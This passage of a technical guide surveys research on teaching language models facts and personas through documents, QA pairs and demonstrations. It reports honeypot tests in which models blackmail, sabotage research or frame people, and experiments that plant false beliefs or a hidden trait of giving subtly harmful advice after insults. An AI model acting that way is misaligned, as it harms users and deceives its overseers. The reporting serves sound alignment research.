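Self-Tuning keeps the practice stage but surrounds each practice article with exercises that a program can make from its text. Some ask the model to give the article's title, pick out its key names or judge whether a statement follows from it. Others ask it to reproduce the article from its topic, fill in a missing name, choose among options or finish a sentence. The training has three stages:

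1. Two passes over the practice articles, their exercises and the practice questions.
2. One pass over the target articles mixed with the practice questions.
3. Two more passes over the target articles, with a small sample of practice questions.

| Model and target documents | Standard recipe | PIT | Self-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, biographies | 5.1% | 11.6% | 31.5% |
| Llama-2 13B, biographies | 10.1% | 19.6% | 39.4% |
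| Mistral-7B, biographies | 13.9% | 23.1% | 36.5% |
| Qwen2-7B, biographies from 2024 | 9.4% | 9.5% | 28.5% |
| Gemma-7B, biographies | 8.6% | 5.9% | 36.8% |
| Llama-2 7B, many topics | 5.7% | 8.7% | 16.5% |
| Llama-2 7B, news | 13.4% | 19.0% | 28.7% |
| Llama-2 7B, films after practice on biographies | 3.8% | 4.5% | 16.4% |

PIT clearly beat the standard recipe on the Llama-2 and Mistral models when the practice and target documents were of the same kind. It added almost nothing on Qwen2 and did worse than the standard recipe on Gemma. It lost most of its advantage when the practice documents were biographies and the target documents were about films, although Jiang and colleagues had used a much broader range of practice articles in their transfer test.

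The training settings account for some of this. Zhang, Peng and colleagues trained on the target articles for only three passes, at a learning rate of 5e-6. After PIT, Gemma's perplexity on those articles was still 4.19, so it hadn't learned them well enough for a fair test of extraction. The Qwen2 result is harder to explain this way, because its perplexity was 1.97, slightly lower than the 2.08 of Llama-2 7B, where PIT more than doubled the accuracy of the standard recipe.

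The re-run also reversed the ranking of PIT and mixing. On the Llama-2 7B biographies, mixing everything scored 20.7%, PIT++ 20.1% and plain PIT 11.6%, each with three passes over the target articles. In the original experiments, PIT had beaten mixing by 6 points. Kou and colleagues warn that published scores for PIT, Self-Tuning and similar methods aren't comparable, because the corpora, models, training orders and tests all differ. But each of these two comparisons was made within a single paper, and they still disagree. Both methods usually beat training on documents followed by questions, but it isn't safe to conclude that PIT beats mixing.

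Self-Tuning's large gains come from both its exercises and its review of the practice questions. Adding the exercises to a PIT-like sequence, without the review, raised accuracy from 11.6% to 23.7%. Reviewing the practice questions alongside the target articles raised it further to 31.5%, compared with 25.9% when the review came just before those articles. Self-Tuning took slightly less total training time than PIT, so extra computing doesn't explain the improvement.

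Exercises about the target articles do not replace practice on other articles. When Zhang, Peng and colleagues trained a model directly on the target articles and automatically generated exercises about them, perplexity fell to 1.08 but accuracy reached only 12.1%, another instance of the perplexity curse.

The Self-Tuning paper describes its method as comparable to giving the original model the article, and their exact-match scores are close, at 31.5% for Self-Tuning and 31.8% for the original model with the article. But exact match penalises correct answers that are worded differently, and the original model had no training in the expected answer style. When a second model judged whether the answers agreed in meaning, Self-Tuning scored 37.3% and the original model with the article scored 55.2%.

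Their examples also show where PIT tends to fail. One article ends by naming a footballer's club, CF Montréal, but the PIT model gave a different club. The model had particular trouble with dates and with facts late in a document. In a sample of 100 questions, it correctly answered about 4% of the questions involving time, compared with 41% for Self-Tuning. The opening date of the Varden Bridge would be a good fact to include in a test because it comes at the end of its document.

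### Starting from a chat model

The PIT experiments don't test whether any chat-tuned model learns more from documents than its base model does, though the paper's title could suggest that it does. The early data were questions about similar documents, in the same style as the test, and contained none of the general conversation, coding or writing tasks that make up ordinary chat training. Even film questions gave the 7B model only one extra point without their articles, so unrelated chat data would be unlikely to produce the full gain.

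*Balancing Continuous Pre-Training and Instruction Fine-Tuning* (2024) describes two ways to add new documents to a chat model's training. A developer can train the existing chat model further on the documents, or train the base model on them and then do the instruction tuning. The first option takes less compute, provided that the chat model keeps its ability to follow instructions.

That condition can fail badly. In *IKnow* (2025), ordinary next-token training on documents, with all parameters updated, cut Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's score on the question set RepliQA from 34.7 to 0.2. The collapse isn't inevitable, since the score on a second question set barely changed and training with LoRA instead raised the RepliQA score to 37.2. But earlier chat training doesn't guarantee that a model can use the documents it is trained on next.

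Zhang, Peng and colleagues found a milder version of the problem with Llama-2-7B-Chat. Training on the target biographies alone lowered its exact-match accuracy from 4.1% to 3.3%. PIT raised it to 13.1%, a little above the 11.6% for the base model, but accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 18.2% to 14.9%. For this reason, they recommend starting from the base model. The practice stage is still worth including if only the chat model is available.

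### A recipe to try

PIT is most attractive when new documents keep arriving and nobody has time to write questions about them. The practice stage can run once, and each new batch then needs only the document stage. Mixing would require training on the practice material again for each batch. For a single batch, mixing is simpler and may work just as well.

A reasonable first attempt with a 7B base model would be:

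1. Collect at least one or two thousand practice documents that resemble the future targets in subject and style. Write about five questions for each, name the subject in every question, and include facts from the end of the document.
2. Set aside some documents as test targets, and keep all questions about them out of training.
3. Train for one pass on the practice questions alone, then for three passes on the practice questions and documents shuffled together. Reshuffle on each pass, and don't group the repeats of an item.
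4. Train on the target documents until their perplexity is close to 1. Ten passes at 3e-5 worked for Llama-2 7B, but other models will need their own learning rate. Mix the practice questions into the first pass, as in Self-Tuning, and keep a small sample of them in the later ones.
5. Run a mixed version with the same data and the same number of passes over the target documents, and compare the two on the held-out questions.

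If the target perplexity is still well above 1, the next run should train longer on those documents before the order is changed. If it is close to 1 and the answers are still poor, automatic exercises on the practice documents are the best-supported addition. The published tests of PIT and Self-Tuning described here used models from 2023 and 2024. The results on Qwen2 and Gemma justify a small pilot before committing to either method for a newer model.

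## Training on documents first and questions afterwards

Most developers still train on documents first, although this order failed on single biographies and usually did worse than pre-instruction-tuning. This is partly for convenience, since they can train an existing model on a set of documents and finish with a modest number of questions, without changing pretraining or collecting practice documents. Ending with questions also makes the model more likely to answer questions afterwards.

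*SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, gives the usual theory behind the order, which is that continued pretraining determines what a model knows and instruction tuning determines how it responds. The institute's team was adapting DeepSeek-V4-Flash to operations research, the mathematics of scheduling, routing and similar planning problems, and ran the same SFT with and without a document stage before it. The document stage raised scores by 2.6 to 5.3 points on three tests, and from 48.7% to 59.4% on a fourth, which checks whether the model sets up a problem with the right mathematical structure.

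These gains are probably somewhat inflated. The document route had more training in total, and the team chose its checkpoint partly by how much it helped on these tests. Many of the documents were worked problems with solution code, and their sources include OptiBench, one of the four tests. The experiment is decent evidence that a document stage is worth adding before SFT, but it doesn't show whether mixing the same material would have worked better.

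### Inject, Align, Recover

Kou and colleagues give a more detailed recipe for this order, with more controls. It starts from a model that already follows instructions and has three stages:

1. **Inject.** The model trains on the documents, rewritten as three kinds of chat task. In continuation, it gets the start of a document and writes the rest. In rewriting, it gets a summary or outline and writes the full document. In reconstruction, it gets only a short, generic reading instruction and writes the full document. The loss covers only the text that the model has to write.
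2. **Align.** The model trains on QA pairs about the documents, with the loss on the answers only.
3. **Recover.** The developer merges the result with the original model to restore abilities that the first two stages damaged.

The simplest merge is an interpolation between two sets of weights:

$$\theta_R = \theta_0 + \lambda\,(\theta_{IA} - \theta_0)$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the original instruction model and $\theta_{IA}$ is the model after Inject and Align. A $\lambda$ of 0 gives the original model, and a $\lambda$ of 1 keeps all of the new training. Kou and colleagues tried values of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, along with nine merges of other types, such as TIES, which keeps only the largest weight changes. They used validation data to choose among the twelve. A candidate had to come within one point of QA-only tuning on questions about the documents and beat it on average general ability. Among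 those that passed, they gave priority to accuracy on the document questions.

They tested the method on two collections, Common Corpus and the Chinese-language CCI, with four models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. Common Corpus supplied 14,258 training questions and 750 test questions, and CCI supplied 10,926 and 575. Language models graded the answers, and partly correct answers counted as correct. In the main baseline, the models trained on the same QA pairs for three passes, without the documents.

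| Corpus and model | Original | QA only | QA only, matched tokens | Documents, then QA | The same, after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Corpus, Llama-3.2-3B | 11.2% | 35.5% | 40.4% | 38.3% | 36.5% |
| Common Corpus, Phi-4-mini | 13.1% | 24.4% | not run | 32.1% | 34.1% |
| Common Corpus, Qwen3-4B | 34.3% | 42.4% | 46.8% | 47.7% | 50.5% |
| Common Corpus, SmolLM3-3B | 15.3% | 32.1% | not run | 36.8% | 37.5% |
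| CCI, Llama-3.2-3B | 29.2% | 53.0% | 53.0% | 58.6% | 55.3% |
| CCI, Phi-4-mini | 27.3% | 40.2% | not run | 46.3% | 39.7% |
| CCI, Qwen3-4B | 70.6% | 75.1% | 72.2% | 75.5% | 76.3% |
| CCI, SmolLM3-3B | 34.1% | 52.3% | not run | 54.6% | 53.9% |

The full method beat QA-only tuning by 3.6 points on average. It also scored 12.1 points higher on general ability, measured as the mean of IFEval (instruction following), MMLU (multiple-choice questions) and MSBench (conversational tasks). The gain on the documents averaged 6.1 points for Common Corpus and 1.2 for CCI. The standard error on a difference between two CCI scores is nearly 3 points, so any individual CCI difference after merging could be due to chance. Each score comes from a single training run, and the last two columns use the best-scoring of five document recipes, which inflates their scores slightly.

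The Common Corpus result also held for larger models. Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters scored 4.8 to 8.1 points higher than with QA-only tuning.

### Separating the documents from the merge

Kou and colleagues merged the models trained on documents but not the QA-only models, so the 12.1-point gain in general ability is weak evidence for the value of documents. Results from the three larger Qwen3 models suggest that merging produced most of the gain. Before merging, two of the three had lower general ability after training on documents than after QA-only tuning, and the third was about the same. Merging then raised general ability by 15 to 24 points and lowered scores on the documents by at most 1.1 points.

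Recovery was also far from complete in some cases. Qwen3-4B scored 65.8% on MMLU before tuning, 8.8% after QA-only tuning on Common Corpus, and only 19.5% with the full method. Guessing among the four options would score 25%, so the tuned models must often have failed to reply with the single letter the test requires. These scores therefore reflect a loss of instruction following as well as any loss of knowledge.

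Merging can also remove what the model learned from the documents. The full method scored lower than QA-only tuning in only one setting, Phi-4-mini on CCI, and the cause was the merge rather than the documents. Merging lowered the model's score there from 46.3% to 39.7%.

The fairest test of the documents' value leaves out the merge and trains the QA-only model on the same number of tokens, which took 11 to 21 passes over the questions. On Common Corpus, training on the documents first then had no clear benefit over QA-only tuning: Qwen3-4B scored 0.9 points higher and Llama 2.1 points lower. For Llama, QA-only tuning with the extra passes also beat the full method, merge included, by 3.9 points. On CCI, training on the documents first still gave higher scores, by 5.6 points for Llama and 3.3 for Qwen3-4B.

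The difference may come from how much of the text the questions covered. Common Corpus had about three training questions for each document passage, while CCI had about one, so repeating the CCI questions still left much of the text uncovered. The two corpora also differ in other ways, and two models are too few to confirm this explanation.

Better questions can also provide some of the benefit of documents. Another baseline used the same number of QA pairs from Common Corpus, generated separately for each model. With three passes over these pairs and no documents, the four models beat ordinary QA-only tuning by an average of 4.8 points, compared with 6.1 for the full method.

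The choice of document task also matters. Averaged over the eight settings and before merging, rewriting alone added nothing to QA-only tuning, while continuation alone added 0.5 points, reconstruction alone 1.6, and an equal mixture of the three 2.9. Rewriting may be weak because the outline already contains the names and figures, so the model can copy "1931" instead of recalling it. Part of the mixture's advantage may come from more training, since it had about 19,000 examples and the only single-task run with a published count had 10,000.

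Developers may not need these tasks. In three settings, Kou and colleagues also trained the same instruction models on the documents with ordinary next-token prediction, then on the questions. The scores were 38.7% with ordinary training and 38.3% with the document tasks in the first setting, 31.2% and 32.1% in the second, and 52.9% and 58.6% in the third, which was Llama on CCI. Only the last difference is large enough to take seriously.

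Merging works with ordinary document training too. *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026) describes merging medical models with their original instruction-tuned versions after continued pretraining. *Balancing Continuous Pre-Training and Instruction Fine-Tuning* instead trains the base model on the new documents, then adds the weight difference between the original instruction model and the original base model. With Llama 3, this scored 4 to 5 points higher on average than training the instruction model on the documents directly.

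### Leaving out the documents

If more or better questions can teach a model much of what the documents would, a developer might skip training on the documents. *Knowledge-Instruct* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2025) does this by turning every fact in a document into instruction data. A language model lists the people, places and other entities in the text, extracts the facts about each, and checks twice for any it missed. It then makes sure that every fact names its entity, removes duplicates and writes paraphrases. Finally, a program puts a template prompt before each one. In the bridge example, the prompt would be a request for a fact about the Varden Bridge, and the response would be "The Varden Bridge opened in 1931."

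They tested this on documents about 23 invented companies, with 690 questions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 81.8% correctly after this training, compared with 4.2% after training on the raw documents, 17.7% after training on 100 rephrasings of each document, and 53.5% after training on a larger synthetic corpus about how the entities relate. Accuracy rose with the number of paraphrases per fact and began to level off at about three.

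The models in the document baselines went on to train on general instruction data, with no questions about the companies or similar documents, so this isn't a direct test against Inject, Align, Recover. Knowledge-Instruct preserved general ability better than the document methods did, perhaps because it trains on the new facts and general instructions in the same stage.

The format may work because it makes the model produce each fact right after the name it belongs to, a link that was missing in the failed biography models. Questions may have little to do with its success, since the prompts only name an entity and the responses are plain statements.

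Knowledge-Instruct also shows that thorough extraction can cover short factual documents almost completely, which weakens the objection that QA data covers only what somebody thought to ask. GPT-4o answered 98.4% of the company questions when given the documents and 95.5% when given only the extracted facts. An argument or a long story would probably be harder to break into separate facts.

Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025), in *From Style to Facts*, compared the formats more systematically. They fine-tuned nearly 700 Gemini 1.5 models and kept the training text per fact roughly constant, at 10,000 characters. QA pairs taught facts better than articles did, even when the test was to complete a sentence in an article. QA training did worse than training on worked reasoning examples when the test required several steps of reasoning. Numbers were harder to learn than other facts, especially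 from articles.

Accuracy also fell as the number of facts grew from 20 to 4,000, although the training data grew in proportion. These were small fine-tuning runs, and Zhao and colleagues expect different trends in continued pretraining.

At larger scales, training on documents can work better than training on QA pairs if the documents are varied enough. *SPA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared training on QA pairs alone with training on synthetic text from seven prompts, which ask for case studies, discussions, teacher-style explanations and so on. With the number of tokens matched, the varied text scored 91.3% and QA pairs 89.6% on questions about Wikipedia passages, a difference that chance could explain. On questions about long stories, the varied text led more clearly, by 57.0% to 52.3%. However, one of the seven prompts asks for QA pairs, so the varied text is a mixture of documents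 and QA pairs. Simple rephrasings of the Wikipedia passages scored 86.9%, below QA pairs.

Results also depend on which model generates the training text. Han and colleagues found that when an 8-billion-parameter model generated it, models learned much more per token from QA pairs than from documents. Using a 70-billion-parameter model instead closed the gap, improving results from documents by 4.5% on average and from QA pairs by only 0.1%.

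Whether or not documents come first, it is sensible to write training answers in the style that users will need. In *Data Quality over Capacity*, Figuerola Hurtado (2026) trained small add-on weights for a Gemma model on document chunks and paraphrases, then on QA pairs. Shortening the answers to one to six words and dropping trivia raised accuracy on 15 documents from 57.7% to 85.7%. Some of this gain may come from an easier test, because the test questions weren't held fixed and they reworded facts that the training questions already covered. Han and colleagues got worse results with bare answers, but their test required a short explanation before the final choice.

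### When to put documents first

This order suits a developer who has an existing instruction model, a fixed set of documents, and questions that cover only part of them. The developer can merge the newly trained model back towards the existing one. The three stages need to run only once because the documents are fixed, whereas pre-instruction-tuning is better suited to a stream of new documents. Training on the documents can also add information that the questions don't cover, as it seems to have done on CCI.

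A reasonable first attempt is to train on an equal mixture of the three document tasks, then on the questions, and then try several merge strengths on validation data. The developer should also tune a second model on question-answer pairs alone, using the same number of tokens, and merge it in the same way. If the two models score about the same, the document stage isn't worth including.

A third run should shuffle the documents and questions together. Kou and colleagues didn't compare against mixed training, so their results support adding documents to questions but don't show that the documents should come first.

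## What persona documents teach and what demonstrations teach

A model with Marlow's persona should describe itself accurately and should act like Marlow even when nobody mentions Marlow's character. Persona documents and demonstrations aren't equally good at teaching both, so a developer needs to know what each teaches before deciding which should come first.

### The same constitution as documents and as chat

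Kutasov and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They took several sets of documents about Claude's constitution, which differed in framing. Some described how Anthropic wants Claude to be, others how Claude tends to behave, and others what Claude prefers to do. They converted each document into a chat. Claude wrote a question that a user might ask about the assistant's values or beliefs, and a lightly reworded version of the document became the answer. They then trained separate models on the documents and on the chats.

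Every form of document training beat chat training on factual recall of the constitution and on a test for hallucination (invented claims). On open-ended questions, document training was only slightly ahead. Kutasov and colleagues think the gap was smaller because these questions partly measure behavior, which chat data generally improves.

Their explanation builds on the usual view that documents supply a model's knowledge and chat data teaches it how to respond. When a training chat contains a detailed answer that the model couldn't have known, the model might learn that the answer is true. It might also learn that the assistant is a character who makes things up when asked about its values.

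*Stick to What You Know* (2026) similarly argues that SFT in general rewards plausible guessing when the training answers go beyond the base model's knowledge. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) instead attributes hallucinations mostly to interference between similar facts. After a model learned that Bergadena, an invented name that sounds like a city, is in Greece, it made errors about real cities such as Milan. Learning the same thing about "Loc_fcfb42" caused no such errors. If the model had picked up a general habit of making things up, the errors would presumably have appeared in both cases.

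Interference can't easily explain Anthropic's result, though, because the documents contained the same new claims about Claude as the chats. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why documents work better.

### How much of the difference comes from masking

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted false facts in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They usually trained the model on 40,000 synthetic documents mixed with an equal number of web pages. They also tried synthetic chats in which the assistant states the false fact while helping someone, such as a user planning a course for apprentice chefs.

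The chats implanted the facts less well than the documents when the user's turns were masked from the loss, but about as well when the loss covered both sides of the conversation. Kutasov and colleagues cite this paper as support for their claim that documents beat chat, but it supports that claim only for chats with masked user turns.

Masking may therefore explain part of the apparent effect of format. The two chat runs used the same kind of conversation, so the chat format alone can't account for the weaker result. Slocum and colleagues don't test why training on the user's turns helps. These turns may help because they add tokens to learn from, some of which may repeat the false fact. Alternatively, a model trained on both turns may learn the exchange as text about the world, as it would an interview on a web page, while a model trained only on the replies learns how the assistant talks.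 In the paper's example chat, the user's request is short and doesn't mention 450°F, which is slight evidence for the second explanation.

How far this applies to Anthropic's comparison depends on why masking does harm. In those chats, the user's turn was just a question and the answer contained the whole document, so masking the question would have hidden almost nothing about the constitution. Masking therefore explains little of Anthropic's gap if it does harm by hiding information, but it could explain much more if the harm comes from teaching a way of talking instead of a fact. Training Anthropic's chat models again with the loss on both turns would help to show which explanation is right.

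The cake experiment doesn't rule out Anthropic's own explanation either. Slocum and colleagues measured whether the model's answers agreed with the implanted fact, and a model with a habit of making things up could still answer 450°F. They also started from a chat assistant, whereas Anthropic started from a base model.

Masking affects how much of the user's text a model retains. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested whether an attacker could recover training prompts from two fine-tuned models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. Computing the loss only on responses reduced near-verbatim recovery in every combination of model and dataset, but didn't eliminate the risk. A developer who masks user turns should therefore put any facts about the persona in the assistant's replies.

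Masking can also make a comparison of formats unfair by changing how many tokens each model learns from. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on either about 2,500 documents or about 2,500 QA pairs that encouraged compassion for animals. On a 26-question test of moral reasoning about animals, the document model scored 76.8% and the QA model 40.4%. But the loss was computed only on the QA answers, which averaged 74 tokens, so the QA model learned from 0.19 million relevant tokens and the document model from 5.12 million, about 27 times as many.

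The gap nearly disappeared after further training on 5,000 ordinary instruction examples, which left the scores at 52.2% and 51.7%. Those examples had nothing to do with animals, yet they raised the QA model's score by 11 points, so the test apparently measures general skill at answering questions as well as compassion. The original 36-point gap alone is therefore weak evidence about the effect of format.

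### Knowing the persona and acting on it

Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared the two kinds of data on knowledge and conduct. They wrote a list of traits for Gemini 3 Flash and trained it on documents describing a Gemini with those traits, on single-turn chats that showed the traits, or on both. To test knowledge, they asked the model abstract questions, such as what three important values are, and scored how well its answers matched the list. Training on documents taught this knowledge much more effectively than training on chats alone.

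The results differed for conduct, which the team measured with four tests that added multi-turn pressure, tool use or both. The training chats contained neither. Chat training improved results on all four tests. Document training improved results on most of them and often added to the benefit of the chats. The team's early document-trained models could list the traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation.

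Documents can also change how a model performs tasks, not just how it describes itself. In the false-fact experiments, Slocum and colleagues gave document-trained models tasks such as writing code for a smart oven, and the models generally used the implanted facts unless they were obviously false. With the total fixed at 40,000 documents, using more kinds of document barely changed the models' answers to direct questions, but it greatly improved their use of the implanted fact in indirect reasoning, such as estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.

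Kutasov and colleagues also found that the best documents either imitated ordinary pretraining text, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, or discussed the constitution openly, as a student might in a report on a country's constitution. They suggest that discussion lets the model explore the details, while other documents present the constitution as a set of prescriptions.

The documents should also connect the trait to the assistant. Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that documents saying AI assistants develop empathy for animals made the model noticeably more compassionate than documents that promoted animal welfare without mentioning AI. This resembles the biography results, where the model could use a fact only if it had attached it to the person's name.

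Even then, a model may describe a trait when asked about it but fail to show it during a task. Apollo Research describes this problem in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, and got large improvements by moving the documents' content closer to the situations in the test. If a model should follow a rule about error handling when it edits TypeScript code, the documents should discuss the rule in that context. An account of how Marlow corrected a client's budget would probably do more for its honesty about budgets than another profile calling it honest.

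### Demonstrating the act or the reasons

The obvious way to change a model's behavior is to demonstrate the right behavior in the situations where it misbehaves. Kutasov and colleagues tried this with honeypots, which are test scenarios that offer the model an unethical way to reach its goal. They measured Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehavior across three honeypots, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

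For training, they generated tens of thousands of similar scenarios. In one, the assistant could sabotage a competing AI system. They kept about 10,000 transcripts, or 30 million tokens, in which a language model judged that the assistant had resisted the temptation. Training on these only reduced the misalignment rate from 22% to 15%, although every transcript showed the right choice in a situation much like the test.

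One likely reason is that the model wrote the responses itself. It already resisted most of these temptations, so the filtered transcripts mostly showed what it would have done anyway. Filtering also doesn't remove the general habits of whichever model wrote the responses.

Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports training Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the Olmo 3 training data. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the responses, the trained model still blackmailed in a test. With the original Olmo responses, which came from other models, the blackmail largely disappeared. Replacing the Gemini responses on just 540 role-play prompts also removed the behavior, but deleting those prompts had almost no effect.

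Kutasov and colleagues got much better results by changing what the responses contained. They generated the responses with an extra instruction in the system prompt, then deleted the instruction before training. The most effective instruction was to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. The assistant resisted the temptation in both the old and new transcripts, but in the new ones it spent more of its response reasoning about its ethical obligations. Training on the new transcripts reduced misalignment to about 3%, and a larger set of about 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%.

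They conclude that showing admirable reasons for an action works better than showing the action alone. The improvement was large enough to make this plausible, and it held when they cut every dataset to 8,000 transcripts. But the instruction also asked for openness and deference to humans, so the new responses may have shown more cautious actions as well as better reasons for them.

### Advice on other people's dilemmas

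In the most efficient dataset, the "difficult advice" transcripts, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. The dataset contained no honeypots. In one example, a security architect for a power grid wants to raise the limit above which automated defences need human approval, because attackers are exploiting the delay. The assistant declines to choose a number. It asks what caused an earlier automated blackout, suggests ways to make approval faster, and recommends that operators and executives take part in the decision.

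Three million tokens of this advice lowered misalignment about as much as the 85 million tokens of honeypots. The model trained on advice also had the best overall score for misaligned behavior on a broader automated assessment. The advice chats resembled the honeypot tests much less than the honeypot transcripts did, so this result makes it more likely that the training changed something general.

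The choice of topic explains only a small part of this success. Kutasov and colleagues generated each transcript in several steps, the last of which had Claude rewrite the response while referring to the relevant section of the constitution. Without that rewrite, the misalignment rate was 19%, barely below the original 22%. Without an earlier step that improved the prompts, the rate was 2%, within the margin of error of the full method. Advice on dilemmas therefore worked well only when the responses closely followed the constitution's principles.

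Google DeepMind's successful trait chats also consisted of single-turn advice, and a model refined each response in a similar way. Together, the two sets of experiments are good evidence for using this kind of data, although neither isolates the effect of using someone else's dilemma.

Demonstrations also teach unintended habits. Google DeepMind wanted Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, but the resulting model asked for clarification even about "What is 1+1?" Each training example was reasonable on its own, but together they contained far too many clarifying questions. In another test, removing responses that opened by validating the user's feelings reduced such openings from 26% to 20%. The score on a safety test stayed about the same, so a developer who looked only at that score would have missed the habit.

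These details matter because SFT may have a lasting effect on a model's behavior. In Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, two Gemini models that had gone through only pretraining and SFT behaved much like the finished versions on a range of safety tests. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of SFT from those of pretraining, and the team doesn't claim the result applies to other model families.

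### Stories and worked cases

Both ordinary text and chats can show conduct and explain it. A story about Marlow finding its own mistake is ordinary text that shows Marlow acting. A memo that works through the same case step by step also shows the action and states the principle behind it. The difficult-advice transcripts are chats, but much of each response explains why one course of action is better than another.

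Stories can also include things a chat can't easily show. Kutasov and colleagues wrote fiction in which the narration follows an AI's decisions and describes how it handles criticism or stays composed in a hard conversation. Adding about 12,000 of these stories (30 million tokens) to their other documents reduced misbehavior on the honeypot tests by a further factor of 1.3 to 3, even though none of the stories targeted those tests. The additional training text could account for some of the improvement, and the researchers don't know whether the psychological content matters or whether any stories about kind, ethical AIs would work.

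*Story Imprinting* (2026) gives more controlled evidence that a model can acquire traits from characters. Most of its experiments used a chat format in which the user asks for a story and the assistant writes one. The assistant therefore demonstrates storytelling, and only the characters, who are all human, show the trait.

In one experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories about people who give advice. In 100 of them, someone insults the adviser, who then starts giving subtly harmful advice. The trained model gave harmful advice in 16% of test conversations where the user became rude, and in none where the user stayed polite. A model trained only on harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9% of the conversations where the user became rude.

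Another experiment conveyed the trait only through narration. The characters gave good advice about spreadsheets and never stated a preference, but their body language suggested that they disliked the work. After training on these stories, the model Kimi-K2.6 chose a spreadsheet task over an emotional support task 16% of the time, compared with 43% after stories with neutral narration and 66% after stories whose characters seemed to enjoy spreadsheets.

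When helpful and dismissive characters had different verbal quirks, the assistant picked up the helpful characters' quirk in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' in about 10%. A developer should therefore give Marlow's good traits to helpful, knowledgeable advisers, and check carefully for bad behavior by otherwise likeable characters. The pattern largely held in a base model trained on the stories as plain documents, but it was much weaker when the researchers mixed in text resembling pretraining data. Real training runs also mix stories with such text, so the effects may be smaller in practice.

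Long fiction may be inefficient training data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested 5,219 stories containing admirable AI systems (about 881 million tokens) and found that synthetic documents about how an AI should behave worked substantially better. Those documents were dense with relevant information, while the AI in the stories was often a minor character. Short stories that centre on the assistant's decisions seem a better choice.

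### Choosing a format

Kutasov and colleagues judge that teaching principles and demonstrating conduct together works best, so most developers will need both. The table lists a suggested starting point for each goal.

| Goal | Format to try first | What to watch |
|---|---|---|
| The model describes its persona accurately, without inventing details | Persona documents of many kinds | Name the assistant in each document, and test for invented claims as well as recall |
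| The same, when the developer has only chat data | Chats with the loss on both turns | Put the facts in the assistant's replies, and compare with a masked run |
| The model applies a trait in one kind of task | Documents with worked cases from that task, then demonstrations | Test what the model does in the task, since good recall isn't enough |
| The model stops one narrow, known misbehavior | Demonstrations in that situation, with reasons in the reply | A better score there may not carry over to other situations |
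| The model acts well in dilemmas nobody foresaw | Advice on users' dilemmas, together with persona documents | Rewrite every reply to follow the persona's principles |
| The model takes on motives, preferences or ways of handling pressure | Short stories that narrate the character's reasons | Give the trait to a helpful character who resembles the assistant |
| The model has the right tone, length and use of tools | Demonstrations | Check the whole dataset for repeated openings and other habits |

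## Where to place persona documents in the training sequence

A developer who has written persona documents for Marlow can use them at five points in training.

| Position | What it requires | What comes after the documents |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout pretraining | A new pretraining run for every revision of the persona | All the later stages |
| In midtraining | A checkpoint from the end of pretraining | SFT, preference training and RL |
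| In a short stage just before SFT | A finished base model | SFT, preference training and RL |
| Mixed into SFT | A base model, and demonstrations to mix with the documents | Preference training and RL |
| After SFT | Any chat model | Nothing, or more chat training |

It takes less compute to test persona documents late in training. Placing them earlier might shape the model more deeply, but it also leaves more training during which the model could forget what it learned from them.

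### The same kind of documents at three points

*Alignment Pretraining* compares the first three positions. It tests the hypothesis that models learn how an AI behaves partly from what people write about AI, much of which describes systems that deceive people or seek power. The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data, and varied the text about AI.

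The test has 4,174 short scenarios based on writing about AI safety. In each, an AI chooses between an aligned action and a misaligned one that would serve its own goals, such as designing a successor loyal to itself. Language models wrote thousands of documents for each of 2,671 scenarios, including news articles, research papers and stories. In these documents, an AI in a similar situation takes the aligned action, and the text explains why it avoided the alternative. The other 1,503 scenarios had no documents.

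The documents made up about 1% of the training text. They reduced the base model's misaligned choices from 45% to 9% on the scenarios they covered, and from 40% to 6% on scenarios they didn't cover. Filtering out most text about AI, without adding anything, reduced misaligned choices on the covered scenarios only to 31%.

All the models then went through the same SFT, on 2.15 million conversations, and the same preference training. With a system prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on the documents. This shows that the effect of the documents can survive a large amount of ordinary SFT. It isn't a fair comparison of documents with post-training, because the post-training safety data mostly concerned harmful requests from users.

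To compare positions, the researchers trained one model with persona documents only in midtraining and another with them only in a final stage of 1 billion tokens, split equally between the documents and repeated midtraining data. Each of these two models was trained on about 500 million tokens of persona documents, compared with about 5.5 billion for the model that had them throughout.

| Position of the documents | Misaligned choices, base model | After SFT and preference training | The same, with the helpful-and-harmless prompt | Average capability score |
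|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 34.9% | 33.5% | 49% |
| Throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% | 45% |
| Midtraining only | 6.0% | 24.2% | 13.8% | 47% |
| Final stage only | 0.9% | 15.2% | 9.4% | 47% |

Among the base models, placing the documents later in training worked better. Post-training then raised the rate of misaligned choices by 14 points for the final-stage model and 18 for the midtraining model, but by only 4 for the model that had seen documents throughout. A developer who tested only the base models would therefore have overrated late placement.

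Even so, the final stage used about a tenth of the documents and did about as well as the full treatment. The 2-point difference after post-training is too small to interpret, because each model comes from a single training run and the published standard errors cover only changes in prompt wording.

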